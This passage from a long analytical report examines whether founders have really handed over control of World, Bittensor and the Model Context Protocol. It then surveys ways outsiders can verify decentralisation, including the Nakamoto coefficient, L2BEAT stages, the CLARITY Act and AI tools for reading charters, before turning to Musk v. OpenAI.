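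Two organisations do most of the project's work. Tools for Humanity, a for-profit company in San Francisco, developed the Orb and World App, a phone app where people can keep their World ID and tokens. Blania runs the company, and Altman was its chair in 2023. The World Foundation, a nonprofit that the project set up in the Cayman Islands in October 2022, oversees the network and has no owners or shareholders.

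Worldcoin's promise to decentralise dates from 2023. WorldDAO's *Governance*, a copy of part of the project's early white paper, commits the foundation to moving towards governance that "involves all of humanity". Schwartz (2023), in *The Sam Altman–backed crypto project Worldcoin announces plans for decentralization*, reports a more specific version from that December. Blania and Remco Bloemen, the foundation's head of protocol, told him that Tools for Humanity would become one of many Orb makers, that other developers might find ways to verify people without scanning irises, and that a DAO would take over the decisions. Blania gave no timetable because, he said, people disagree about what decentralisation means. He may be right, but without a timetable there is no date after which anyone could say the promise was broken.

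The founders transferred a good deal to the foundation, much of it before the token launched in July 2023. The foundation received the patents on the Orb's design and iris recognition, and the network's blockchain programs, brand and web domains. It also took over the token treasury, legal responsibility for the personal data that Orbs collect, and the power to decide who may add Orbs to the network. Tools for Humanity can therefore no longer use those patents to keep out a rival Orb maker. The foundation could still refuse to admit one, and the licence for the Orb's hardware restricts how others may use the design.

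Tools for Humanity kept most of the practical work. In December 2023 it was the only manufacturer of Orbs. Each one cost thousands of dollars to make, and a newcomer would also have to satisfy privacy regulators, which made permission to compete less valuable. Biometric Update's *World rebrand comes with governance shuffle, promise of decentralized ownership* describes how, by the October 2024 name change, the company was asking people to call it a "contributor" to World instead of its parent. It still owned and operated World App. A foundation that wanted to change how people use their World IDs would need the company to build the change into the app, or would have to persuade users to install a different one.

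The foundation's independence from the company is also doubtful. Schwartz found that two of its three directors had been early employees of Tools for Humanity and that the third was not publicly named. Bloemen had also worked at the company. By October 2024 the board had four members, one of them an unnamed professional director based in the Cayman Islands. Under the foundation's founding documents, the board must use "best efforts" to carry out the community's recommendations, subject to the directors' legal duties. This is stronger than a right to be consulted, but the directors would be the first to decide whether a recommendation conflicted with their duties.

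Most blockchains count votes by token because they cannot verify whether a thousand accounts belong to a thousand people or to one. World can verify this, so it could give each person one vote, and the tokens of founders and investors would then carry no extra weight. The white paper left open how token holders and World ID holders would share power, and therefore how much insiders' tokens would matter.

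However, one vote per person would let whoever makes and approves the Orbs decide who can vote. A dishonest manufacturer could enrol people who do not exist. Binding votes are therefore risky while one company makes all the Orbs, and each additional manufacturer is also a risk. The foundation needs a way to inspect Orbs before it can safely hold binding votes or add manufacturers.

Later events suggest that the company remained central to the project. Crowdfund Insider's *World Foundation Remains Focused on Building WLD-Native Economy Across World Protocol* reports that the foundation paid Tools for Humanity 93.7 million WLD for work completed in 2025, the first time it had paid the company in tokens. That work, done two years after the interview, included designing a new Orb and setting up its production line. A foundation may reasonably hire the people who know the technology best, but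 the price would be harder to trust if former employees of the company still sat on the board that agreed to it. If World ever adopts token voting, payments like this one will also give the company more votes.

In June 2026, just after announcing layoffs from its staff of about 500, Tools for Humanity published "The Simple Plan". According to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*, the company will charge apps that check whether a user is human, while people with a World ID pay nothing. It will cut back in most countries to concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and adapt the Orb so people can use it without an operator. The plan does not mention the earlier goal of a universal basic income.

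Biometric Update describes these decisions as the company's, and they determine who pays for World ID and where people can easily get one. A change in business strategy does not necessarily break a promise about a network. But the fees give Tools for Humanity a new reason to keep its position, since a rival that could verify people just as well would compete for the same customers. The fees could also help the company keep its promise if they made Orbs profitable enough for other manufacturers to want to build them.

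### Bittensor

Bittensor pays people in its token, TAO, for AI work such as training models. It consists of subnets, which are separate projects with their own developers and kinds of task. The network regularly creates new tokens, called emissions, and each subnet depends on its share of them to pay contributors.

Bittensor's promise is less definite than World's, with no single date or list of things to hand over. Sam Dare, the founder of a subnet developer called Covenant AI, said people were drawn to Bittensor by the premise that "no single entity controls it". In the visible arrangement, three people, known as the triumvirate, manage the multisig for network upgrades, an account that acts only when enough of its key holders approve. This prevents one person from changing the network alone, provided that the key holders decide independently. If two signatures out of three are enough,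 anyone who can count on two of the members controls upgrades without holding a key.

Dare alleges that this is what happened. Covenant AI announced on 9 April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor, and The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes the statement Dare posted on X. Dare wrote that Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, "maintains effective control over the triumvirate" and makes changes whenever he likes. Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant for growing too big to manage. According to Dare, Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets, took away its power to moderate its own community channels, shut out its infrastructure, and sold tokens in large, visible amounts during the conflict.

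Covenant was an important developer, so its grievance was harder to dismiss than a small project's would have been. It had trained Covenant-72B, a language model, across the network in what Dare called the largest decentralised training run of its kind.

Steeves did not address the accusations in his first posts that evening. He denied them later, though the reports of his denials are second-hand. crypto.jobs' *Bittensor Co-Founder Addresses Governance Concerns Following Covenant AI Departure* (2026) reports that he said he had not suspended the emissions and had recently sold less than 1% of his tokens. TodayOnChain's *Covenant AI Leaves Bittensor Amid Decentralization Concerns, TAO Drops 18%*, a summary of a Cointelegraph article, adds that he said he had no special privileges and called his sales ordinary market activity.

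The two sides therefore agree that Steeves sold tokens but disagree about why. His figure of 1% is a weak answer because it compares the sales with his own holdings, while the effect on a subnet depends on their size relative to normal trading. It also means he kept more than 99% of his tokens and could sell again in a future dispute. On emissions, Steeves and Dare contradict each other directly, unless payments to Covenant's subnets fell for a reason other than an order from Steeves. The blockchain's records should show when the payments changed and which account, if any, caused it. They are less useful for judging the central accusation, because they can show who signed an upgrade but not whether a signer was doing what Steeves wanted.

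Dare also had money at stake. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* reports that Covenant sold about 37,000 TAO for roughly $10.2 million as it left, or about $276 each. TAO fell from around $338 before the announcement to $285 within two hours. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* gives a later low of $262, about 22% below the price before the announcement. It asks whether Dare was a whistleblower or had carried out a "rug pull", in which insiders sell their tokens and abandon a project. Dare could have been angry about real interference and also keen to sell. The fall in price shows that investors thought Covenant's departure mattered, but it isn't evidence of who controls the triumvirate.

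In one of the posts that The Block quotes, Steeves proposed a change that he called "lock-based subnet ownership". A team's claim to own a subnet would depend on locking up tokens to show long-term commitment. Investors would see an owner unlock its tokens well before it sold them, so they would have time to react. They could also back another team to run the subnet. Steeves also predicted the first subnets that "run headless", without a team in charge.

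This would require subnet owners to give more public notice of their plans, which would protect investors from a developer who leaves suddenly, as Covenant did. It would not address Dare's complaint about the people who can change the whole network, because the triumvirate's powers would stay the same.

A pledge to decentralise Bittensor within 18 months would be more relevant, but The Block quotes two posts from that evening and neither sets such a deadline. If the period began with Covenant's exit, it will end in October 2027, so it is too early to call the pledge broken. Its value depends on exactly what it says about when the 18 months began, whether the triumvirate must give up its multisig, and who would receive it. Steemit's broken promise showed that good intentions offer little protection while the founder's side keeps its power.

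### The Model Context Protocol

MCP is in a stronger position than World or Bittensor because Anthropic, its creator, has put part of the promise into legal form. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024. On 9 December 2025 it announced in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) that it was giving MCP to a new body under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after widely used open-source software. The stated aim was to keep MCP "a neutral, open standard". By then the protocol had more than 10,000 active public servers, the programs that connect AI models to particular tools or data, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported it.

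mcp.directory's *MCP Foundation 2026* suggests that Anthropic wanted neutrality so that rivals could invest in a protocol they would have hesitated to build on if Anthropic owned it. This is plausible, though the largest rivals had adopted MCP before the transfer. Neutral ownership may have mattered more for persuading them to stay.

#### The legal transfer and the trademarks

MCP now belongs to a legal entity within LF Projects, the company that holds many of the Linux Foundation's projects. Contributors keep the copyright in what they write and license it to everyone on the same open terms, so Anthropic cannot take other people's contributions private, and a dissatisfied group could legally fork the protocol.

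Such a group would still need a different name unless the trademark's owner let it use the old one. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Communities and Trademarks* (2020) explains that a company that owns its community's trademark has an advantage over all the other companies there. Google therefore insisted that the Linux Foundation own the name of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Engineers from the companies involved then agreed on what a product had to do to be called Kubernetes.

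According to mcp.directory, the MCP trademarks now belong to LF Projects. The public registers are less clear:

- In the United States, TrademarkDir's *MPC* covers a related mark with the letters in a different order. It records a change of ownership on 18 March 2026, three months after the announcement, and lists LF Projects beside Anthropic.
- The full name had no such entry a month earlier. TrademarkDir's *MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL* showed Anthropic as the only owner in February 2026.
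- In Canada, the intellectual property office still named Anthropic as the applicant after an examiner's report in April 2026, as CIPO's *MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL* (2025) shows.

Registers often lag behind the contracts they record, and the March entry suggests that Anthropic was working through the transfer. But until the transfer of the full name is complete in every country, ownership of the most valuable part of the brand is less certain than the announcement implied.

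#### Who approves changes

Anthropic said in its announcement that MCP's governance would "remain unchanged". Model Context Protocol (2025) had introduced the first formal version of that governance system in July, and the system still determines how the protocol develops. Anyone can propose a change in writing, but a maintainer has to take it up. The Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss proposals and vote on them.

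Two Lead Maintainers, also titled "Benevolent Dictator for Life" in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) governance rules, rank above that group. They can veto any decision, appoint and remove Core Maintainers, and administer all the project's infrastructure. One is David Soria Parra, who helped create MCP at Anthropic. In April 2026, he announced that the other would be Den Delimarsky, who works at Anthropic (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services (AWS) became a Core Maintainer at the same time. Another Core Maintainer, Nick Cooper, works at OpenAI.

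The rules for changing this system also favour the two Lead Maintainers. Only a Lead Maintainer can propose an amendment, which then needs the support of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers, a group that includes the Lead Maintainers. If both vote in favour, they need four of the other six members, whom they have the power to replace. LF Projects must also agree to any amendment, and its approval is the only one fully outside their control.

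Soria Parra wrote these rules and submitted them on 5 December 2025, four days before Anthropic announced the donation. He argues in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025) that letting every maintainer propose amendments could make the project unstable, and that electing a new leader would be slow and disruptive. So if one Lead Maintainer leaves, the other picks the successor. The succession rules cover a leader who resigns or can no longer serve, but not one who abuses the position. He also chose a five-day comment period over a 30-day one, saying that five days would allow at least one meeting cycle, although the group meets only every two weeks.

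MCP had no procedure for amending its rules before this proposal, so the proposal added limits as well as protecting the leaders. Seats also belong to individuals rather than their employers, so if Delimarsky left for Google, he would keep his position and Anthropic would have no right to fill it. According to a Model Context Protocol proposal on governance, the maintainers chose this arrangement partly to prevent any one organisation from capturing the project. It works well against a company that wants to buy influence, but less well against one that already employs the person with the final say, because he depends on it for his salary and hears its priorities every day.

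#### What membership buys

The new body, the Agentic AI Foundation, lists a price of $350,000 for Platinum membership, which guarantees a seat on its governing board. There are eight Platinum places, and none is vacant. AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took them at the launch, according to the founding announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Gold members pay $200,000 for the right to nominate candidates for a shared seat. Silver membership starts at $5,000 for the smallest companies. Universities and nonprofits can join free but get no vote.

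A board seat carries no vote on the protocol. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), the board decides on budgets, new members and which projects to accept, while each project keeps full control of its technical direction. A bank that paid $200,000 because it disliked a security rule in MCP would still have to write a proposal and persuade the maintainers. Paying members can still influence MCP indirectly. The eight Platinum members each have a representative on the committee that reviews new projects, and could in principle admit a competitor to MCP or decline to fund work that its maintainers wanted.

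Anthropic has one of eight guaranteed seats on the Agentic AI Foundation's board, so it cannot dominate it. But Google and Amazon, which both own large stakes in Anthropic, each have one of the other seats. *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the board's first chair came from AWS, an Amazon subsidiary, and that the foundation had 146 members by February 2026.

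Since the transfer, the maintainers have continued to work much as before. Soria Parra wrote in April that the system had held up through two releases of the specification. The arrangement has not yet faced a serious dispute between Anthropic and most other users, and neutral rules might not be enough even then. According to mcp.directory, Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, has conceded that one company's product could come to dominate through speed or popularity. Toolmakers would then follow whatever that product supported, regardless of who had approved the official specification.

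### Why founders keep control early, and when the reason expires

Founders have good reasons to keep control at the start. A new network has bugs that somebody has to fix quickly. Its users have little experience of its problems and may not bother to vote. World's white paper argues that democratic decisions are slow and expensive, which helps when a community amends its constitution but hinders a network in "the initial growth phases". It calls an early handover without a well-tested plan "a failure mode". The warning is reasonable, since turnout in token votes is usually low.

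Founders rarely say when those phases end. World had issued about two million World IDs when the white paper appeared and reported 11 million verified monthly users in 2025, so it no longer seems to be in an early phase. By June 2026, however, Tools for Humanity was cutting staff and looking for revenue, and a company in trouble also needs to act fast. If growth and difficulty both justify waiting, founders can always find a reason to delay the handover.

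Some reasons for these powers last longer than others. The need for quick repairs could justify letting three people install emergency fixes on Bittensor for several years. It would never have justified letting one of them cut off a developer's income, which is what happened if Dare's account is right. At World, somebody will always need to inspect Orbs, since a bad one could fill the network with fake people. That need justifies having an inspector, but it doesn't justify having the main manufacturer run the app or its former staff run the foundation.

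A protocol may always need someone with the final say. If fifty companies each added their own features to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), it would soon stop being a common format, so someone has to be able to refuse them. This explains why MCP has a Lead Maintainer, but not why the existing leaders should choose the next one or why nobody else may propose a change to the rules. In an MCP document on how people advance in the project, the position is "Reserved for project founders", with succession as the only other way in.

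MCP's maintainers took the programming language Python as one of their models. Python also had a Benevolent Dictator for Life, its creator Guido van Rossum, until he stepped down in 2018. Its core developers have since elected a council of five, no more than two of whom may work for the same employer. Python shows that a widely used technical project can replace its founder with an elected group and remain coherent. But Python was almost thirty years old by then and MCP is two, so the comparison does not show that Anthropic is late. The case for waiting did weaken sooner for MCP, because competitors worth trillions of dollars came to depend on it within its first year.

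A founder who wants to wait could say in advance which event or date will end the delay. World could introduce binding votes once a second, unrelated company has made Orbs for a year. Bittensor could replace the triumvirate after a fixed number of upgrades without an emergency. By the end of 2027, MCP's Core Maintainers could gain the right to propose amendments and elect a Lead Maintainer. Founders might still have good reasons to postpone these changes, but they would have to explain those reasons to people who had been expecting the changes.

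| | World | Bittensor | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Many Orb makers and governance by the community | No single entity in control | A neutral, open standard |
| Date | 2023, with no deadline | No single founding date; an 18-month pledge would end in October 2027 if counted from April 2026 | 9 December 2025 |
| Transferred | Patents, code, brand and treasury, to the World Foundation | Upgrades, to a three-person multisig | Legal home, to LF Projects; trademark records incomplete in spring 2026 |
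| Kept | World App, Orb design and production | Steeves: large token holdings and, according to Dare, control of the three | Two Lead Maintainers with Anthropic ties hold the veto |
| What happened next | Company announced fees and a retreat to fewer countries in June 2026 | Covenant AI left in April 2026; Steeves denied its charges | Delimarsky became the second Lead Maintainer in April 2026 |

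## How can outsiders tell whether control has been given up?

Public records alone cannot settle the dispute over who controls Bittensor, and the same problem arises with trusts and company boards. Outsiders can often find out who formally holds a power, but it is much harder to find out whether that person would use it against the founder.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Securities filings are usually the best evidence about a listed company. The company has to describe its share classes, largest shareholders and important contracts, and investors can sue over false statements. Outsiders learned the exact terms of Anthropic's Class F share from a filing. But a filing describes a company only as of one date, and companies can withhold sensitive terms, as Anthropic did with Google's revenue targets. Private companies such as OpenAI disclose much less.

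A charter shows who elects the directors and who must consent to a change, but not what shareholders have promised one another in separate contracts, such as Anthropic's unpublished voting agreement. A trust deed can show the most important facts about trustees, such as who can remove them and who can rewrite their powers, though trusts seldom have to publish their deeds.

Public token records show how many tokens each account holds and how it voted, but they are poor evidence about the people behind the accounts. One person can open a thousand accounts, and an exchange can hold many customers' tokens in a single account.

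Published code shows what a program would do, but outsiders also need to know whether it is the code being run. On a blockchain, anyone can check by comparing the published code with the code the network uses. Users can't make that comparison on a company's own servers, so they need some other proof. One method is remote attestation, in which a chip takes a digital fingerprint of the software a device has loaded and signs it with a key built in by the chip's manufacturer. Someone who trusts the manufacturer can then check that fingerprint against the published code.

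Attestation could show that a particular World Orb was running the published software when it scanned someone, but not who could install a different version the next day or what happened to the data after it left the device. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests investigating a stricter form of attestation, in which two parties sit in a room with a computer and establish exactly what code it is running.

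### What the records leave out

An investor may have privately promised to vote with the founder. In the United States, investors who agree to act together must disclose the agreement if they together hold more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares, but people who vote with tokens often face no such rule. Investors can also hide shared ownership by spreading a stake across several companies or accounts.

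Staff loyalty doesn't appear in any document. Nobody could have learned from OpenAI's governing documents that most of its staff would side with Sam Altman in 2023. Informal vetoes are just as hard to see. If colleagues drop every idea a founder is likely to dislike, the founder never has to vote against one, and the voting record shows no disagreement.

Outsiders usually learn from a dispute, such as Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI or Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor, whether control has been given up. By then, people have already built on the system.

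Hidden influence is also hard to disprove, which is unfair to honest founders, because no document can prove that they have no side agreements. They can, however, sign a public statement that none exist. The statement could be false, but a court or an investor could punish a specific lie more easily than silence.

### Counting independent parties

The Nakamoto coefficient, named after Bitcoin's anonymous creator, is the smallest number of parties that together pass a control threshold. To calculate it, list the parties' shares from largest to smallest, p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. For a threshold T, the coefficient is the smallest k for which

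p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ > T.

Suppose the four largest holders of a token have 20%, 15%, 10% and 8%. The first three hold 45% together, so it takes all four to exceed 50%, and the coefficient is four. Now suppose one investor secretly owns the last three of those holdings. That investor has 33% and needs only the 20% holder to reach 53%. The true coefficient is two, but anyone calculating it from the public record would still get four.

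Turnout changes the result again. If the small holders own the other 47% of tokens but vote only a tenth of them, the votes cast come to 57.7% of all tokens. A majority is then just under 29% of all tokens, which the secret investor holds alone, so the coefficient falls to one.

The measure is therefore only as accurate as the analyst's knowledge of who controls each account. Outsiders may also not know who is behind a body with an impressive name. In *Keynote*, a talk at an Ethereum conference, Kiepuszewski (2024) said that outsiders could not tell whether a project's "committee" was just one server.

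The coefficient also depends on which layer of a system the analyst counts. A network might have a thousand validators and an upgrade key that any two of its three holders can use together. Its coefficient would be in the hundreds if the analyst counts validators, but two if the analyst counts key holders. On the day of the Steem takeover, changing the rules still required 17 validators, but a few large accounts had just installed all the elected ones. An analyst should calculate the coefficient for each layer that can force a change on its own and use the lowest result.

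The coefficient also depends on whether a company counts as one party or several. For Anthropic's general vote, it is one if the founders' company counts as a single party, and four if its seven members count separately. Either count is valid, but the second treats four co-founders like four strangers, even though co-founders are much more likely to agree.

### L2BEAT's stages

A more detailed test exists for rollups, which are blockchain systems that process transactions separately and record the results on a larger blockchain, usually Ethereum. Users deposit money in a program on Ethereum, so anyone who can change that program may be able to take the money. L2BEAT, a research group that Kiepuszewski founded, has sorted rollups into three stages since June 2023. The table lists the current requirements that concern control, taken from L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*.

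| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in control | A few organisations | Code, with a security council able to overrule it | Code |
| Who can challenge a false result | At least five outsiders | At least five outsiders | Anyone |
| Notice before an unwanted upgrade | No minimum | Seven days, unless the council makes the change | 30 days, except for bugs that software has detected |
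| What the council can do | No rule | Approve any change with 75% of its members | Act only on errors that the blockchain itself can confirm |

L2BEAT's rules for a Stage 1 council apply the idea behind the Nakamoto coefficient. A council needs at least eight members, and several keys belonging to one organisation count as a single member. Suppose a council has eight keys and requires six signatures, and one company holds four of the keys. L2BEAT would count five members. The company and any two others could reach six signatures, so three of the five members, or 60%, could control the council. The council would therefore fail both the size and threshold requirements.

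Many rollups accept a result unless somebody proves it false within a challenge period. In 2026, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* cut the minimum challenge period from seven days to five for Stage 1 and left it at seven for Stage 2. The two extra days guard against an attack by most of Ethereum's validators. L2BEAT decided that Stage 1 did not need this protection because users at that stage already face a more likely danger from a council that can change the software instantly.

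The stages measure who is in control, not whether users' money is safe. L2BEAT's longer explainer, also titled *The Stages Framework* (2025), warns that a team can easily launch a Stage 2 project that is "very unsafe", for example because nobody has properly audited its code. Handing control to code makes users safer only when the people in charge are a bigger risk than bugs in the code. *Beyond Stage 2* argues that even the top stage is too weak, since a Stage 2 rollup may still censor its users or shut down after giving them 30 days to leave.

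L2BEAT's questions are useful beyond rollups. Anyone judging World or Bittensor could ask how many unconnected people must agree to a change and how long users have to leave before it takes effect. The 30-day rule, though, depends on users being able to take what they value with them. Rollup users can withdraw their money, but a company that leaves the Model Context Protocol loses its connections.

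### The "mature blockchain" test

American lawmakers have tried to write a test of control into law. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act, would divide the regulation of tokens between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Under the House version, a token's issuer would have fewer reporting duties once its blockchain was "mature". The Congressional Research Service's *Crypto Legislation* (2025) quotes the bill's definition of a mature blockchain as one "not controlled by any person or group of persons under common control".

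The House version adds more concrete conditions. The token's value must come substantially from people using the blockchain, the system may not restrict or privilege any users, and certain holders must own less than 20% of the tokens. The issuer would certify to the SEC that its blockchain was mature, so the first evidence that a founder had given up control would often come from the founder's own company. The SEC would assess the claim.

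If the 20% limit applied to every holder separately, it would guarantee a Nakamoto coefficient of at least three, because two holdings below 20% cannot add up to 50%. But the guarantee works only if the holders are separate and most other people vote. In the example above, the 20% holder could sell one percentage point, and the public record would show nobody over the limit while one investor secretly owned 33%.

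The Senate's July 2026 substitute text of the *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* instead bases its test on whether a token's value depends on its issuers' efforts, and lets the issuers certify when those efforts have ended. It also uses the term "coordinated control" but leaves the SEC to define it later.

The text partly defines what the SEC may count as coordinated control. DAO members would not be a group acting together merely because they vote on the same proposals. They would count as separate people unless they were under common control or had agreed to exercise control jointly. The SEC could consider only activities relevant to joint control, a limit that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026) describes as a protection for decentralised governance. According to the U.S. Senate's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity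 Act* (2026), emergency security measures would not count as coordinated control if they were transparent, limited, defined in advance and not dominated by one party.

These exceptions are sensible, because developers who rush to fix a bug together should not lose their network's legal status. But they make the outcome depend on whether the SEC can find a private agreement, which is among the hardest things for outsiders to see. The Senate text deals better with founders who sell just before an inspection. A founder who owned at least 4% of the tokens at any time in the previous three years would still count as a "related person", and the text limits how much related persons can sell to the public.

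Neither version is law. On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against taking it up. EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reported that the bill was still awaiting further action on 22 October. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

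### A name, a date, a number and a stop

L2BEAT and the CLARITY Act deal with blockchains, and neither would be much help in judging Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a standard that could apply to any organisation that develops or uses advanced AI. In October 2026 they asked AI companies to state publicly who can stop a dangerous decision, and set out four things that an answer must contain:

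- An identifiable person who owns the decision, rather than a committee or a job title.
- The date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so.
- A number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
- A stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

They argue that an answer lacking any of the four should be published as a non-answer. They warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because a supervisor who stops many projects may be vigilant or may be catching mistakes the company should have caught earlier. They prefer to count decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop a project.

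The standard is about stopping dangerous decisions, but it needs little adjustment to cover promises to give up control. A founder would say who had received the power and when, and report how often the recipient had decided against the founder's wishes. For Anthropic's trust, the names and dates are public. No case of the trust stopping a decision is publicly known, so Anthropic could meet the fourth requirement only by saying that there has been none or by arranging a test.

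Requiring one named owner suits a chief executive better than a trust, which has several trustees so that no one decides alone. A trust could meet the requirement by publishing how each trustee voted. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, and they disclose this interest. The standard is still useful because it is easy to apply and immediately rules out vague promises.

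### AI tools for reading charters

Even when the documents are public, few people can work out what they allow when read together. To find out who can approve a merger at Anthropic, for example, a reader has to combine rules about share classes, board seats and a nominating committee. Forethought proposes AI tools, which it calls "charter tech", for this work.

Its main example is a "governance dynamics analyser", a program that would read a charter or a set of community rules and map the roles, permissions, voting thresholds and rights of appeal, noting where the text was unclear. It would then predict how people would behave under the rules, search for ways to abuse them, and suggest safer wording. Applied to SpaceX's charter, it should show how few shares Musk needs to keep control of the board. Forethought suggests testing early versions on DAOs and open-source projects, which change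 their rules often enough to show whether the predictions come true.

The same program could help someone take over an organisation by finding a weak clause before its defenders do. Forethought proposes making the tools widely available so that defenders can find the weaknesses too. That works better for a DAO, which can amend its rules in weeks, than for a trust whose deed only a supermajority can change. These tools also can't account for agreements that nobody has given them.

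Forethought describes an AI auditor that could check secret documents. A company and an outside party would agree on a list of questions. The auditor would read the company's confidential records, answer only those questions, report how complete its access was, and delete the data. For example, it could report whether a trust deed let shareholders dismiss the trustees without revealing the rest of the deed. Forethought thinks the most useful versions will be hard to build, and accepts that an institution might falsify the records it hands over. Using Anthropic's own model to audit Anthropic would also create an obvious conflict of interest.

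### Disclosure against security and privacy

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a full map of who holds each power also shows attackers where to apply pressure. If six people can jointly change a network, an attacker who knows their names may try to bribe, hack or threaten them.

Base, a large rollup, publishes short biographies of the individuals on its security council, including the country where each is based. For members that are organisations, Base's *Security Council* gives the organisation's name but not that of the person who signs for it, to protect "personal privacy and to enhance security". Outsiders can use the biographies to help judge how independent the members are. One member, for instance, is a former core contributor to Base.

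L2BEAT lets council members use pseudonyms as long as those are public. Pseudonyms protect members, but they weaken the rule that one organisation's keys count as one member, because outsiders cannot tell whether two pseudonyms belong to colleagues or even to the same person. A proof-of-human credential such as World ID could show that eight anonymous signers were eight different people, but not that they had different employers.

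There are strong reasons to keep signers' home addresses, where they keep their keys, and unrepaired flaws secret. The case is much weaker for the rules on who appoints trustees and how many votes can remove them. A hostile investor could use those rules, but the largest shareholders, who are best placed to exploit them, probably know them already. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing the existence and outcome of each important decision and leaving the evidence with an independent supervisor. An auditor could similarly confirm that the signers were unconnected without naming them.

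### Can anyone verify a power that nobody has used?

Starknet, another rollup, shows how hard it can be to know whether an unused power would work. If its usual operator breaks down or refuses someone's transactions, any three of the twelve members of its security council can take over the work. In theory, this safeguard fails only if ten members refuse, leaving two. But the work needs a lot of computing and coordination, and L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* questions whether the council could do it in time. Nobody had specified how a censored user would contact the council.

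L2BEAT proposed a "walkaway test", under which a rollup's Stage 1 protections would have to work even if its council disappeared. One respondent objected that this was a Stage 2 requirement and would leave too little difference between the two stages. The list of discussions in L2BEAT's *Methodology & Framework* shows no activity on the proposal since December 2025, so L2BEAT has probably not adopted it.

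Outsiders can learn part of the answer from a drill. A council could take over a test network while outsiders watched, or a company could show that a safety committee's order halts a release. This would prove that the mechanism works, but not that its holders would use it in a real dispute. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which raised concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest ones. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that supervisors also record their decisions not to act, so that others can review them.

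A long record of agreement with the founder is weak evidence of whether the founder still has control. Suppose an independent board would oppose its founder on one important decision in ten. The chance that it agrees with the founder n times in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35% for ten decisions and falls below 5% only at 29. Anthropic's trustees, who mainly appoint directors, may need many years to make that many decisions, and outsiders would also have to know what the founders wanted each time.

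It can be easier to verify that a founder no longer has a power than that someone else would use it. A founder who claims to have destroyed an upgrade key may have kept a copy, and no inspection can rule that out. But a blockchain program can be changed so that it accepts no key at all, which anyone can confirm by reading it. Aztec, a rollup designed for private transactions, did this in June 2026. Its token holders revoked all ownership of the main program, according to The Defiant's *Aztec Reaches L2Beat Stage 2 After Governance Revokes Rollup Contract Ownership*, so its developers can no longer alter it, even to repair it. Earlier that month, someone took about $2.1 million from a program belonging to an older Aztec product that the team had shut down three years before.

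## Who can enforce such a promise, and what has happened when they tried?

Aztec's users don't need anyone to enforce its promise, but most other promises to limit a founder's control depend on someone who notices a breach, has standing (the legal right to bring the claim to court) and is willing to spend years on the case.

| Possible enforcer | Source of the right | What they must show | Usual remedy | Main obstacle |
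|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Company law and the charter | Directors broke a duty or a charter rule | Court order, or damages paid to the company | Courts defer to directors |
| Donors | Trust law | They gave for a specific purpose and the charity abandoned it | Assets go back to that purpose | Proving the terms of the gift, and suing in time |
| Attorneys general | Charity and consumer law | Misuse of charitable assets, or deception | Court order, penalties or a settlement | Limited staff and political priorities |
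| Trustees | Trust deed and special shares | Often nothing, if they hold the votes | Replacing directors | Someone else may be able to replace them |
| Contract partners | The contract | Breach of a term | Damages, or an order to perform | They can agree to drop the term |
| Token holders | Voting rules in the software, and sometimes securities law | Enough votes, or a false statement that cost them money | A vote, or compensation | Concentrated votes and no contract with the founder |
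| Users | Terms of service and consumer law | A broken term or deception, and usually a loss | Compensation, or leaving for a fork | Losses too small to justify a lawsuit |

### Musk v. OpenAI

The most thorough court test so far came from a donor, Elon Musk. He gave OpenAI about $38 million, including $12.7 million for rent on its offices until September 2020, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Musk says he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax-exempt status disclosed no agreement with him, so his case relied heavily on emails and testimony.

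The most important emails date from September 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit arm because they doubted that donations would pay for AGI. Musk's own plan for raising money was to attach OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. He wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to the nonprofit. Sam Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and Greg Brockman gave similar assurances. That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they became a "b-corp" (a for-profit company with a social purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". The judge thought that a jury could read the notes as evidence of deceit. In the same notes, Brockman also wrote "don't want to say that we're committed", which could mean he was trying to avoid a promise he might break.

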